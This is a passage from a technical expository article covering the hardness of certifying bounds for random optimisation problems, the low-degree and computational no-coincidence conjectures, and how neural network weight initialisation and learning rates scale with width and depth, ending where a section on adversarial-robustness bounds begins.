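For one fixed choice of signs, the value is normal with variance $2/n$, so it reaches $t$ with probability at most $e^{-nt^2/4}$. There are $2^n$ choices, so by the union bound the maximum is below $t$ for almost all large matrices if $t > 2\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 1.665$. The true maximum is close to 1.526, according to a formula that the physicist Giorgio Parisi found and mathematicians later proved.

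The largest eigenvalue λ of W gives a certificate. If $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues and $v_k$ the corresponding perpendicular unit eigenvectors, then

$$\lambda n - \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, s_i s_j = \sum_k (\lambda - \lambda_k)(v_k \cdot s)^2 \ge 0 ,$$

so the maximum is at most λ. This holds for every matrix, and for a typical large one λ is close to 2.

| Quantity | Value for a typical large matrix |
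|---|---|
| Signs of the top eigenvector's entries | 1.273 |
| True maximum | 1.526 |
| Union bound, valid for most matrices | 1.665 |
| Largest eigenvalue, a certificate for the given matrix | 2 |

Finding good signs is much easier than certifying that no better ones exist. Andrea Montanari found a polynomial-time algorithm that gets as close to 1.526 as desired, assuming a widely believed conjecture from physics. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that a quantum algorithm called QAOA also reaches the optimum, in a limit where n goes to infinity before the number of rounds does. Neither algorithm certifies that the signs it finds are nearly optimal.

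Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify an upper bound of 2 − ε for any fixed ε > 0. They construct matrices that look random but have a maximum close to 2.

1. Draw W at random and keep its eigenvalues, a small fraction δ of which lie near 2. Rotate the eigenvectors so that the space spanned by the top δn of them nearly contains a randomly chosen sign vector. That sign vector then gives a value of at least 2 − ε/2.
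2. Suppose an algorithm certifies 2 − ε. On ordinary random matrices its output is usually about 2 − ε or less, but on the altered ones it must be at least 2 − ε/2. So the algorithm can tell the two kinds of matrix apart.
3. It could then also solve another problem. Given (1 − δ)n random vectors in n dimensions, decide whether they are unrestricted or all nearly perpendicular to some hidden sign vector. The standard eigenvalue test fails at this problem. Bandeira and colleagues prove that polynomials in the data also fail, in an average sense, up to degrees almost as large as n.

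Adding a large multiple of the sign vector's outer product to W would also raise the maximum, but it would push an eigenvalue above 2, as a bias in the entries did for a matrix of random signs. The rotation leaves every eigenvalue unchanged. Hiding a solution so that it is hard to detect is called quiet planting.

Convex relaxation, a common approach to optimisation, replaces the sign vectors with a larger set over which the maximum is easy to compute, so its answer is always an upper bound. If the evidence is right, no polynomial-time relaxation can give a bound below 2 − ε for typical matrices, even though other algorithms find nearly optimal signs.

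### Refuting random 3-SAT formulas

A random 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause involves three variables chosen at random and forbids one of their eight joint settings, also chosen at random. A fixed assignment satisfies all the clauses with probability $(7/8)^m$. By the union bound, almost no formula is satisfiable once m exceeds about 5.2n. Refuting a formula means certifying that no assignment satisfies it.

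In 2002 Uriel Feige hypothesized that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute most random formulas when m is a large constant multiple of n. A weaker version rules out only algorithms that also never reject a formula in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the clauses. Feige used this weaker version to show that several worst-case problems are hard to approximate, including dividing a network into equal halves with few links between them.

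Polynomial-time refutations are known when $m$ is above order $n^{1.5}$. The main step concerns a related problem, 3-XOR, in which each constraint requires the product of three signs, $s_i s_j s_k$, to equal a random sign $b$. Let $T$ be the number of satisfied constraints minus the number violated, which equals the sum of the terms $b\,s_i s_j s_k$. For fixed signs, $T$ is typically about $\sqrt{m}$ in size, and the union bound shows that $T$ is usually below about $1.18\sqrt{mn}$ even for the best choice of signs.

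T is cubic in the signs, so we can't bound it directly with an eigenvalue. One way around this is to square it.

1. Group the constraints by their first variable. Then $T = \sum_i s_i q_i$, where each $q_i$ is a quadratic form in the signs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $T^2 \le n \sum_i q_i^2$.
2. Expanding the squares pairs up constraints with the same first variable. A constraint paired with itself contributes 1, which makes m in total. There are about $m^2/n$ other pairs. Each contributes a random sign times $s_j s_k s_{j'} s_{k'}$, where the constraints' remaining variables are j, k and j′, k′.
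3. Put these random signs in an $n^2$-by-$n^2$ matrix, with a row for each pair (j, j′) and a column for each pair (k, k′). Their contribution is now a quadratic form in the $n^2$ products $s_j s_{j'}$, so it is at most $n^2$ times the matrix's norm. Each row has about $m^2/n^3$ nonzero entries. If this number is large enough, the norm is about twice its square root, or $2m/n^{1.5}$.

Together these steps give roughly

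$$T^2 \le nm + 2mn^{1.5} .$$

The bound on T is thus about $\sqrt{2m}\,n^{3/4}$. It is larger than the best possible typical-case bound by a factor of order $n^{1/4}$, and it improves on the trivial bound m only when m is more than about $2n^{1.5}$. With 10,000 variables and ten million constraints, it certifies that no choice of signs satisfies more than about 72% of the constraints. The union bound shows that the true maximum is below 52% for most such systems.

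For a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, the number of satisfied clauses is 7m/8 plus one eighth of a sum of linear, quadratic and cubic terms. The cubic part is a 3-XOR sum. The linear part is easy to bound, and an eigenvalue bounds the quadratic part. With 10,000 variables and ten million clauses, the bounds on the three parts together show that no assignment satisfies more than about 95% of the clauses, which refutes the formula.

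### Short refutations that are hard to find

In 2006 Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek proved that most formulas with more than a constant times $n^{1.4}$ clauses have short refutations. Their refutations begin with the linear and quadratic bounds, which still work at this density.

The linear bound implies that a satisfying assignment would make about 1.5 of the three parts of a clause true on average. The quadratic bound implies that all three parts would be equal in at least about a quarter of the clauses. Those parts must all be true, because the assignment satisfies every clause. The other clauses then contain one true part on average, and since each needs at least one, nearly all of them have exactly one. A satisfying assignment therefore makes an odd number of parts true in almost every clause, so almost every clause also holds as a 3-XOR constraint.

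The refutation then lists many groups of about $n^{0.2}$ clauses each. Every variable appears an even number of times within a group, so multiplying the group's 3-XOR constraints together cancels all the signs $s_i$. The groups are chosen so that this leaves 1 = −1, which means at least one clause in each group must break the 3-XOR pattern. If the groups overlap little, there are more such clauses than the linear and quadratic bounds allow.

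Such a list is easy to check, but Feige, Kim and Ofek's method for finding one takes about $2^{n^{0.2}}$ steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

| Number of clauses | For n = 10,000, ignoring constants in the last two rows | What holds for most formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2n | 52,000 | No satisfying assignment exists |
| Order $n^{1.4}$ | 400,000 | A short refutation exists |
| Order $n^{1.5}$ | 1,000,000 | A polynomial-time algorithm finds a refutation |

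### Random tensors and sparse vectors

The same gap appears for random tensors. For an n-by-n-by-n array of random signs $A_{ijk}$, the maximum of $\sum A_{ijk}x_i x_j x_k$ over unit vectors x is typically of order $\sqrt{n}$. Treating the array as a matrix with n rows and $n^2$ columns certifies a bound of order n, and the squaring method for 3-XOR improves this to order $n^{3/4}$. Sum-of-squares lower bounds suggest that polynomial-time algorithms can't certify a much smaller bound.

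Another example is the restricted isometry property, which helps in recovering a signal from few measurements. A matrix with m rows and more than m columns has this property for sparsity k if it nearly preserves the length of every vector with at most k nonzero entries. A net argument shows that most random matrices have it for k up to about m divided by a logarithm. A simple way to certify it is to check that no two columns are close to parallel, but this works only for k up to about $\sqrt{m}$, ignoring logarithms. For larger k, low-degree calculations suggest that certification takes more than polynomial time.

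### The evidence for hardness

Proving that certification is hard in any of these cases would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could compute the true maximum or decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Researchers instead have evidence that particular classes of algorithm fail.

One such class searches for sum-of-squares certificates. A certificate of degree d for the bound B expresses B minus the quantity as a sum of squared polynomials, using $s_i^2 = 1$ to simplify, with no polynomial of degree above d at any step. A computer can search for one in time $n^{O(d)}$. The eigenvalue certificate above has degree 2. In *A Tight Degree 4 Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (2019), Kunisky and Bandeira proved that degree 4 still gives a bound of 2 for large n.

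Ghosh, Jeronimo and colleagues (2020), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick via Planted Affine Planes*, extended this kind of lower bound to degrees as large as a small power of n. They studied the problem of proving that random vectors do not all lie in two parallel planes equally distant from the origin. For 3-SAT, the sum-of-squares lower bounds that Bandeira and colleagues cite suggest that refutation is hard unless m is well above $n^{1.5}$.

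The low-degree method considers tests that compute a polynomial of the data. Let Q be the distribution of ordinary random instances and P the distribution of instances with a hidden structure. The advantage at degree D is

$$\max_{\deg f \le D} \frac{\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_Q f}} ,$$

the largest difference in averages that a polynomial of degree D or less can produce, measured in standard deviations. If the advantage stays bounded for D somewhat above log n, the method predicts that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell P from Q. The choice of log n comes partly from eigenvalues. About log n rounds of power iteration are usually enough to compute the largest one accurately, and this amounts to evaluating a polynomial of degree about log n.

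When Q consists of fair coin tosses, the advantage is zero exactly when any D of the entries under P are also independent fair tosses. For example, the 8,191 parity signs have zero advantage at degree 2, although linear algebra immediately distinguishes them from fair tosses. Similarly, in 3-XOR, low-degree polynomials can't distinguish a random system from one with a hidden solution when m is well below $n^{1.5}$, but Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can once m is slightly above n. Gaussian elimination fails if even a small fraction of the constraints are wrong, so Wein's survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) calls $n^{1.5}$ a "robust" threshold, arguably more meaningful than the true one.

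The third kind of evidence is a reduction, which turns a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another, as in the argument about the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. Reductions between random problems are rare because they must produce instances with the right distribution. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* that nobody knows how to reduce even refuting random 4-SAT to refuting random 3-SAT when the number of clauses is n raised to a power greater than 1.

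Researchers have made more progress with worst-case reductions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies the best possible hardness results for many approximation problems. Those reductions build specially structured instances, so they don't show whether random instances are hard.

### The low-degree conjecture is false

In 2018 Samuel Hopkins turned the low-degree prediction into a precise conjecture, with conditions meant to exclude tricks like Gaussian elimination. In the version for networks, Q links each pair of n points independently with probability one half. The distribution P must not depend on how the points are numbered. Noise then replaces each entry of a sample from P, with some fixed probability, by a fresh coin toss. The conjecture is that if the advantage is bounded at degree $(\log n)^{1+c}$ for some c > 0, no polynomial-time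 algorithm can reliably tell the noisy P from Q.

Buhai and colleagues refuted a broader version, which predicted longer running times for higher degrees. They constructed networks with zero advantage up to a degree that is a power of n, and gave a method that detects them in time $n^{O(\log n)}$. This running time is only slightly more than polynomial and far below the predicted time.

*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou, Rosen and Sudan, April 2026) gave noisy XOR problems that a polynomial-time algorithm solves, although the low-degree prediction is that they take exponential time. These problems don't satisfy the symmetry condition, so they don't refute the polynomial-time conjecture.

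Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved it in July, using networks that satisfy all the conditions.

1. Give each point a hidden list of bits, which are the values of certain polynomials at a point described by only about log n bits. A random rule then decides from two points' lists whether to link them, and a final shuffle hides the numbering. The rule is linear in each list when the other is fixed.
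2. Choose the lists so that no small set of them is linearly dependent. Any $(\log n)^2$ links, up to a constant factor, are then exactly independent fair coin tosses, so the advantage is zero up to that degree. (Other versions of the construction reach any fixed power of log n.)
3. To detect the structure, pick about log n points as anchors and about $\sqrt{n}$ other points. For each of the others, write down its links to the anchors as bits, together with the products of those bits in groups up to a certain size.
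4. In an ordinary random network, the resulting $\sqrt{n}$ columns are almost always linearly independent. In Mao's networks, every column without noise contains values of low-degree polynomials in about log n variables. These polynomials form a space of much smaller dimension, so the columns are dependent. If the noise rate is small enough, enough columns escape it entirely for the dependence to survive.

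The test takes time proportional to the number of possible links. Mao concludes that a corrected conjecture must also exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise. Finding a natural condition that does this is an open problem. A much stronger symmetry condition is enough. If P is unchanged by every reordering of its entries, not only by renumbering the points, then vanishing low-degree advantage means that no test of any kind works after noise.

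The evidence about the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model is weaker than it was, but parts of it are unaffected. The theorem that low-degree polynomials can't find the hidden sign vector is still true. To rule out every fast algorithm, Bandeira and colleagues also assumed that the low-degree prediction is correct for that particular problem. Mao's networks contradict the general conjecture that would have supported this assumption, but not the assumption itself. The sum-of-squares lower bounds don't depend on that conjecture.

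### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

A certificate must never be wrong. We could instead ask for a short explanation of why an instance is unusual, and allow it to be misleading occasionally. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In 2025, Eric Neyman proposed a precise version of this idea in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The center seeks mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave.

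The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that takes a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, V accepts C with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
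- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V does not accept with any π.

To see why property P would be an outrageous coincidence, suppose that a random circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all the possible inputs. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n} .$$

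For n = 20, this probability is about $e^{-1{,}048{,}576}$. One distribution Neyman suggests uses circuits with $n^2$ layers of n gates, each gate acting on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than $e^{161{,}000}$ such circuits, so we wouldn't expect even one of them to have property P by chance. Yet some circuits do have it, such as one that flips every bit. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure of this kind, which a short advice string can point out.

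The 99% is essential because at 100%, V would accept exactly the circuits with property P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short refutation, which most complexity theorists doubt. With 99%, V may also accept circuits that only have a suspicious structure. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. By the same calculation, it has property P with probability about 1/e. Some circuits of this kind will have the property by luck, so V has to accept based on the unchanged bits alone.

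Earlier versions of the conjecture were too easy or rested on a bad model of chance. One asked for explanations of circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could try a few random inputs, and many random circuits are constant. Another, about graphs with far more triangles than expected, is provably true. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the center's researchers call that setting too simple to be interesting.

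They also drew small reversible circuits at random from those with property P, and could immediately see why each one had it. This gives little information about large circuits, and they acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

One objection is that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. Some computer programs, for example, stop after exactly 100 steps for no deeper reason. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, replies that we should judge a coincidence against the number of similar statements. If it takes 10 bits to specify an event with a 1% chance, there are about a thousand such events, and around ten of them should happen for no reason. Property P is so unlikely that we wouldn't expect it to occur by chance even once among all the possible circuits. This reply relies on the presumption that circuits without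 visible structure behave like random rearrangements, which is close to what the conjecture is meant to establish.

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, De Bona argues that the 99% is a stronger requirement than it looks. Under an extra assumption about how one problem can be translated into another, the conjecture implies a version in which V wrongly accepts an arbitrarily small fraction of circuits, though V's running time may grow quickly as that fraction shrinks. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. But disproving it would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, so a disproof is likely to be very hard.

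The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. Neyman suspects that, if true, it is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because there may be no way to rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. It might still be possible to find an algorithm V that very probably works.

Also, even if an explanation exists, people may not be able to find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast algorithm can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A scrambled circuit could still have a short explanation, made up of the original circuit, the reason it has property P, and the random choices used in the scrambling. Like the refutations of Feige, Kim and Ofek, this explanation would be easy to check but hard to find. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan to avoid this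 problem for neural networks by recording structure as it forms during training.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose replacing the circuits with neural networks that have random weights. The rare property is then that no input in a large set makes all the outputs negative. They prove that the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent in suitable wide, deep networks, so this property is very unlikely to arise by chance. They argue that if the conjecture is true, it is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network, but if it is false, networks that nobody can explain may be common.

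In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi, who worked at the center until January 2025, calls the principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. Mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for centuries without creating a formal language for them, and Matolcsi thinks creating one would be a revolutionary achievement. In its 2026 account, the center still treats the principle as a foundation of its research but concedes that its researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to correct an estimate.

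## How a neural network's starting weights are scaled

A program usually draws a neural network's starting weights at random, without looking at the data, so the independence we could only presume for the primes holds here. The designer also chooses the typical size of the weights, and square-root cancellation determines which size works.

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its n inputs,

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i ,$$

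and passes it through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a network of width n, each layer has n neurons, and their outputs are the inputs of the next layer.

### One weighted sum

Suppose the weights $w_i$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the output is $y = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i$. For any fixed inputs $x_i$, the cross terms in $y^2$ average to zero, so the variance of $y$ is $\sigma^2 \sum x_i^2$. If the inputs have size about 1, this is about $n\sigma^2$. To keep the output at about size 1, we need $\sigma^2$ to be about $1/n$.

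At width 4,096, weights with standard deviation 1 give outputs of about 64, while weights with standard deviation 1/64 give outputs of about 1. With the smaller weights, the worst-case output for inputs of +1 or −1 is $\sum |w_i|$, or about 51 if the weights are normally distributed. This happens when every input has the same sign as its weight, which has probability $2^{-4096}$ if the signs are random. No single input can do this to every neuron in the layer, because the scaled weight matrix has an operator norm of about 2 and so at most roughly doubles the length of any input.

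Yann LeCun and colleagues recommended a variance of 1/n in 1998. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio also considered the gradients, which travel backwards through the network during training. The gradient at one input of a layer is a sum over all the layer's outputs, so it keeps its size if the variance is one over the number of outputs. They compromised between the two variances with $2/(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, which equals 1/n when all layers have the same width.

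Neither rule accounts for ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Since y is equally likely to be positive or negative, this halves its average square. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) therefore doubled the variance of the weights to 2/n. They also showed that scaling the weights correctly for either the forward or the backward direction is enough. One layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the mismatches in the other direction cancel along the network, leaving only the ratio between the widths at its two ends.

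### Fifty layers

If each layer multiplies the size of the signal by β, then L layers multiply it by $\beta^L$. The table gives the effect of 50 ReLU layers of width 4,096.

| Starting weights | Factor per layer | Factor after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 | 45 | $6 \times 10^{82}$ |
| Variance 1/n (LeCun, Glorot) | 0.71 | 0.00000003 |
| Variance 2/n (He) | 1 | 1 |
| He's rule, weights 5% too large | 1.05 | 11.5 |
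| He's rule, weights 5% too small | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The first result is too large for single precision, whose maximum is about $3 \times 10^{38}$. In the experiments of He and colleagues, a 30-layer network learned with their rule but made no progress with Glorot's, because the gradients had almost vanished. A 22-layer network learned with either rule, though it started improving sooner with He's. He and colleagues also explained why some earlier networks had stalled. In one with ten convolutional layers, a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 made the gradients reaching the second layer about 17,000 times too small.

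These variances are averages over all random networks, and a single network can behave differently. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that under He's rule, layer outputs keep their size as depth increases but depend less and less on the input. Most neurons in deep layers have a large positive or negative mean and vary only slightly around it.

In a very wide network, the signals from two perpendicular inputs become more aligned with each ReLU layer. The calculated cosine of the angle between them is 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 0.99 after fifty. Batch normalisation, which gives each neuron mean zero and a fixed variance across a batch of examples, counteracts this alignment.

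### Why updates add up like n

In each training step, the program computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the network's error, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If δ is the derivative of the error with respect to a neuron's output y, then the derivative with respect to $w_i$ is $\delta x_i$. A step based on one example changes $w_i$ by $-\eta\delta x_i$. When the same input comes back, the output has changed by

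$$\Delta y = -\eta\delta \sum_{i=1}^n x_i^2 .$$

Every term in this sum has the same sign, so the total is of order n instead of $\sqrt{n}$. For a different input x′, the sum becomes $\sum x_i x'_i$. Qiu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that this sum is usually of order n too, because both signals have passed through the same weights. Even perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one ReLU layer.

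Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η. If each weight's change has the same sign as its input, the output changes by $\eta\sum|x_i|$, or about 0.8ηn for n standard normal inputs.

| | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical starting weight, with variance 1/n | 0.063 | 0.016 |
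| Change in output at η = 0.001, signs unrelated | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| Change in output at η = 0.001, signs matching | 0.20 | 3.3 |

A learning rate that works at width 256 could therefore be far too high at width 4,096, where one step can change an output of size 1 by 3.3. To keep the change the same at both widths, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to $1/n$, here from 0.001 to 0.00006, while the starting weights shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

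This is the central rule of maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). It makes the updates in every layer as large as possible without letting the outputs grow with width. They proved that in the usual parametrisation a very wide network stops learning new features, meaning that its hidden layers hardly change during training. With plain gradient descent, for example, the output layer needs a learning rate of order $1/n$ but the hidden layers need one of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a single rate low enough for the output layer is too low for the rest.

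μP also starts the output weights at order 1/n instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The gradients that reach earlier layers depend on the output weights, so changes in the last hidden layer might line up with those weights. In that case n terms of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ would add up to $\sqrt{n}$.

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) restated μP using operator norms. The norms of both the weights and the updates should be of order $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$, which is 1 for a square matrix. A random matrix with entries of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ satisfies this. But an update from a single example has rank one, like the all-ones matrix, so entries of size η give it a norm of ηn, and the learning rate must be of order 1/n.

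The scaling rule lets developers find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that this works for networks without nonlinear functions such as ReLU between the layers.

### Dividing attention scores by √d or d

An attention score is a sum of d products, one for each coordinate of a query vector and a key vector. If the coordinates have size 1 and unrelated signs, the score is about $\sqrt{d}$ in size, so the standard transformer divides it by $\sqrt{d}$. If training makes the query line up with the key, the score is of order d, so μP divides it by d.

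Suppose d = 128. Dividing the dot product by $\sqrt{d}$ gives a score of about 1 for unrelated vectors and 11.3 for identical ones. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so a score of 11.3 has about 80,000 times the weight of a score of 0. Dividing by d instead gives about 0.09 for unrelated vectors and 1 for identical ones, and a score of 1 has only 2.7 times the weight of a score of 0.

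In practice the choice often matters little, because developers usually widen a model by adding attention heads and keep d fixed. The two rules then differ only by a constant factor, which developers can tune on a small model.

### Adding more layers

In a transformer, each block adds its output to the signal instead of replacing it. The outputs of L blocks with random weights have unrelated directions, so their sum grows like $\sqrt{L}$, and multiplying each by $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{L}$ keeps the signal's size stable. However, the changes that training makes in different blocks tend to reinforce one another, so their sum grows like L.

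Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, show that the best multiplier $\alpha$ depends on how many matrices each block contains. With one matrix per block, $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{L}$ works if each update also has norm $1/\sqrt{L}$, since the $L$ blocks then contribute changes of size $1/L$ that add up to 1. With two matrices, part of the effect comes from changing both at once. Under the same scaling, this part totals $L \cdot L^{-1/2} \cdot L^{-1} = 1/\sqrt{L}$, which shrinks toward zero as the network gets deeper. Using $\alpha = 1/L$ and updates of norm 1 preserves it.

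Zheng and colleagues trained small language models built from transformer blocks, which contain several matrices each, with widths up to 4,096 and depths up to 256. With α = 1/L, the best base learning rate (the rate before scaling) hardly changed with width or depth, whereas with $1/\sqrt{L}$ it shifted as depth increased. The usual parametrisation sometimes seemed to work across depths, but partly because transformers rescale the signal between layers. Without that rescaling, the usual parametrisation became unstable, while the 1/L rule still worked. Their theory covers only infinitely large networks. With one training method, the usual parametrisation reached a lower error after tuning.

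### Measuring alignment during training

Whether sums in a real network grow like $\sqrt{n}$ or n is something we can measure. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, defined an alignment exponent for each layer,

$$A = \log_n \frac{\|Wx\|}{\|W\|\,\|x\|},$$

where each norm is the root-mean-square size of the entries. It is 1/2 when the weights and inputs are unrelated and 1 when they line up completely.

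In language models of width 4,096, the exponent started at 0.5, as expected. It then rose, but in the feed-forward layers it never exceeded 0.8. With 4,096 terms, an exponent of 0.8 makes the sum about 12 times the square-root estimate, compared with 64 times for complete alignment. Under μP, the output layer's exponent briefly exceeded 0.9.

These results suggested that a learning rate of order 1/n might be too cautious. Everett and colleagues tested this by training tens of thousands of models, with widths from 128 to 16,384 and up to 26.8 billion parameters. When they used Adam with hidden-layer learning rates proportional to 1/n, the best constant of proportionality changed by only about a quarter over this 128-fold range of widths, both in μP and in the usual parametrisation. With rates proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the best constant fell by a factor of more than 15, although the final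 error was often slightly lower than with 1/n. The best learning rate therefore scaled more like 1/n than $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though the measured alignment was far from complete.

They also found that learning rates could be reused without μP. With separate, well-tuned rates for each type of layer, the usual parametrisation did better than μP, and its 15.3-billion-parameter model outperformed the 26.8-billion-parameter μP model.

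### Why the alignment of updates fades

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured the alignment of updates separately from the alignment of the weights. According to μP, the relative change an update makes to a layer's output should be about $\sqrt{n}$ times the relative change it makes to the weights, where $n$ is the layer's width. At width 4,096, the factor is 64. In their language models, this held only briefly at the start of training, and the factor then fell to about 1 at every width.

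One reason is that each step averages over a large batch. Suppose a batch contains B examples with unrelated inputs and gradients. When one input appears again, its own part of the update contributes n terms of the same sign. Each of the other B − 1 parts contributes a random sum of size about $\sqrt{n}$, and together they add up to about $\sqrt{Bn}$. The batches of Kosson and colleagues contained 1,048,576 tokens. At width n = 4,096, an input's own contribution would be 4,096 and the rest would add up to about 65,536, so square-root cancellation again determines the size of the change.

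An example's own contribution outweighs those of the other examples in the batch only when the width is much larger than the batch size, as in the infinite-width theory. Early in training, different examples have similar gradients, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling. This similarity fades as training continues. Meanwhile, the weights become more aligned with the inputs, because they increasingly consist of past updates.

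If the factor is about 1 at every width, the weights should change by the same percentage per step at every width. The 1/n rule alone doesn't achieve this, but adding weight decay can. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, for a constant λ. The weights eventually settle at a size where decay balances the updates, and the percentage change per step is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If λ rises as η falls to keep ηλ fixed, this percentage no longer depends on width.

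Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well across widths when they kept ηλ fixed and poorly when they kept λ fixed. They conclude that the lasting benefit of the 1/n rule comes from taking smaller steps early in training, when alignment is high. Starting with a low learning rate and raising it exponentially gave much of the same benefit without the rule.

Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, studied a type of transformer that keeps its weights and signals at fixed lengths and needs no weight decay. The alignment exponents of the accumulated updates were briefly high, then settled at about 0.5 to 0.6. As a compromise, they used a learning rate of order $n^{-3/4}$. When the width increases fivefold, this rule lowers the rate to 30% of its original value, while μP lowers it to 20%. The best base rate stayed almost exactly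 the same from 0.26 to 3.22 billion parameters, but drifted slightly under μP.

### Controlling the update directly

Some newer training methods avoid the question of alignment by controlling the whole update matrix. Muon, for example, replaces all the singular values of the gradient matrix with 1 before multiplying by the learning rate η. For a square matrix, the update changes the layer's output by a vector exactly η times as long as the input, whatever the input's direction. The alignment exponent of each update is 1/2, and the same learning rate should work at every width.

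The rule depends on the version of Muon. A popular variant multiplies the update by $0.2\sqrt{n}$ to match Adam's typical step size, so its learning rate must fall like $1/\sqrt{n}$, according to Zheng and colleagues. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) describes the correct scaling for Muon as unsettled. Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* that the best learning rate for Scion, a related method, does not depend on the width of the hidden layers.

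Using the wrong scaling rule can hide a good method's advantage. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, Muon and two similar methods trained models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters about 1.4 times as fast as Adam with weight decay. Without the correct scaling, this advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. Even with the correct scaling, the best learning rate sometimes drifted at realistic widths.

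### How long the starting description lasts

The random draw guarantees square-root cancellation only until the first update. After that, the starting weights can still behave as if random, even though the full weights no longer do. Shigida and colleagues measured how the starting weights act on the changes that training makes to the signal and found that the exponent stayed at 1/2. This suggests that μP's extra reduction of the output weights was unnecessary in their models.

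Weight decay gradually shrinks the starting weights' contribution during training. In one experiment, Kosson and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.004 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1. Each step at that rate multiplies the starting weights' contribution by 0.9996, so 2,500 such steps reduce it to 37% of its original size and 10,000 reduce it to about 2%. By then the weights consist almost entirely of past updates. Designers chose the starting weights to produce cancellation, but whether the later weights also produce it depends on the data and the training method, and so far researchers have had to measure it to find out.

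## Worst-case bounds carried through the layers of a network

While a network's weights are still random, we can calculate how a small change in its input spreads through its layers. Suppose each input to a random ReLU network with five layers of 1,000 neurons may change by up to ε. A random perturbation typically changes a neuron further on by about 1.4ε, while the worst perturbation changes it by about 36ε. The smallest limit we can prove with the simplest method is 3,600,000ε.

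The difference between the last two numbers matters to anyone who needs a guarantee. An image classifier may label a photo correctly but mislabel it after changes a person would hardly notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Searching without finding one doesn't prove that none exist, so a guarantee needs an upper bound on the effect of any allowed change.

### Interval bound propagation

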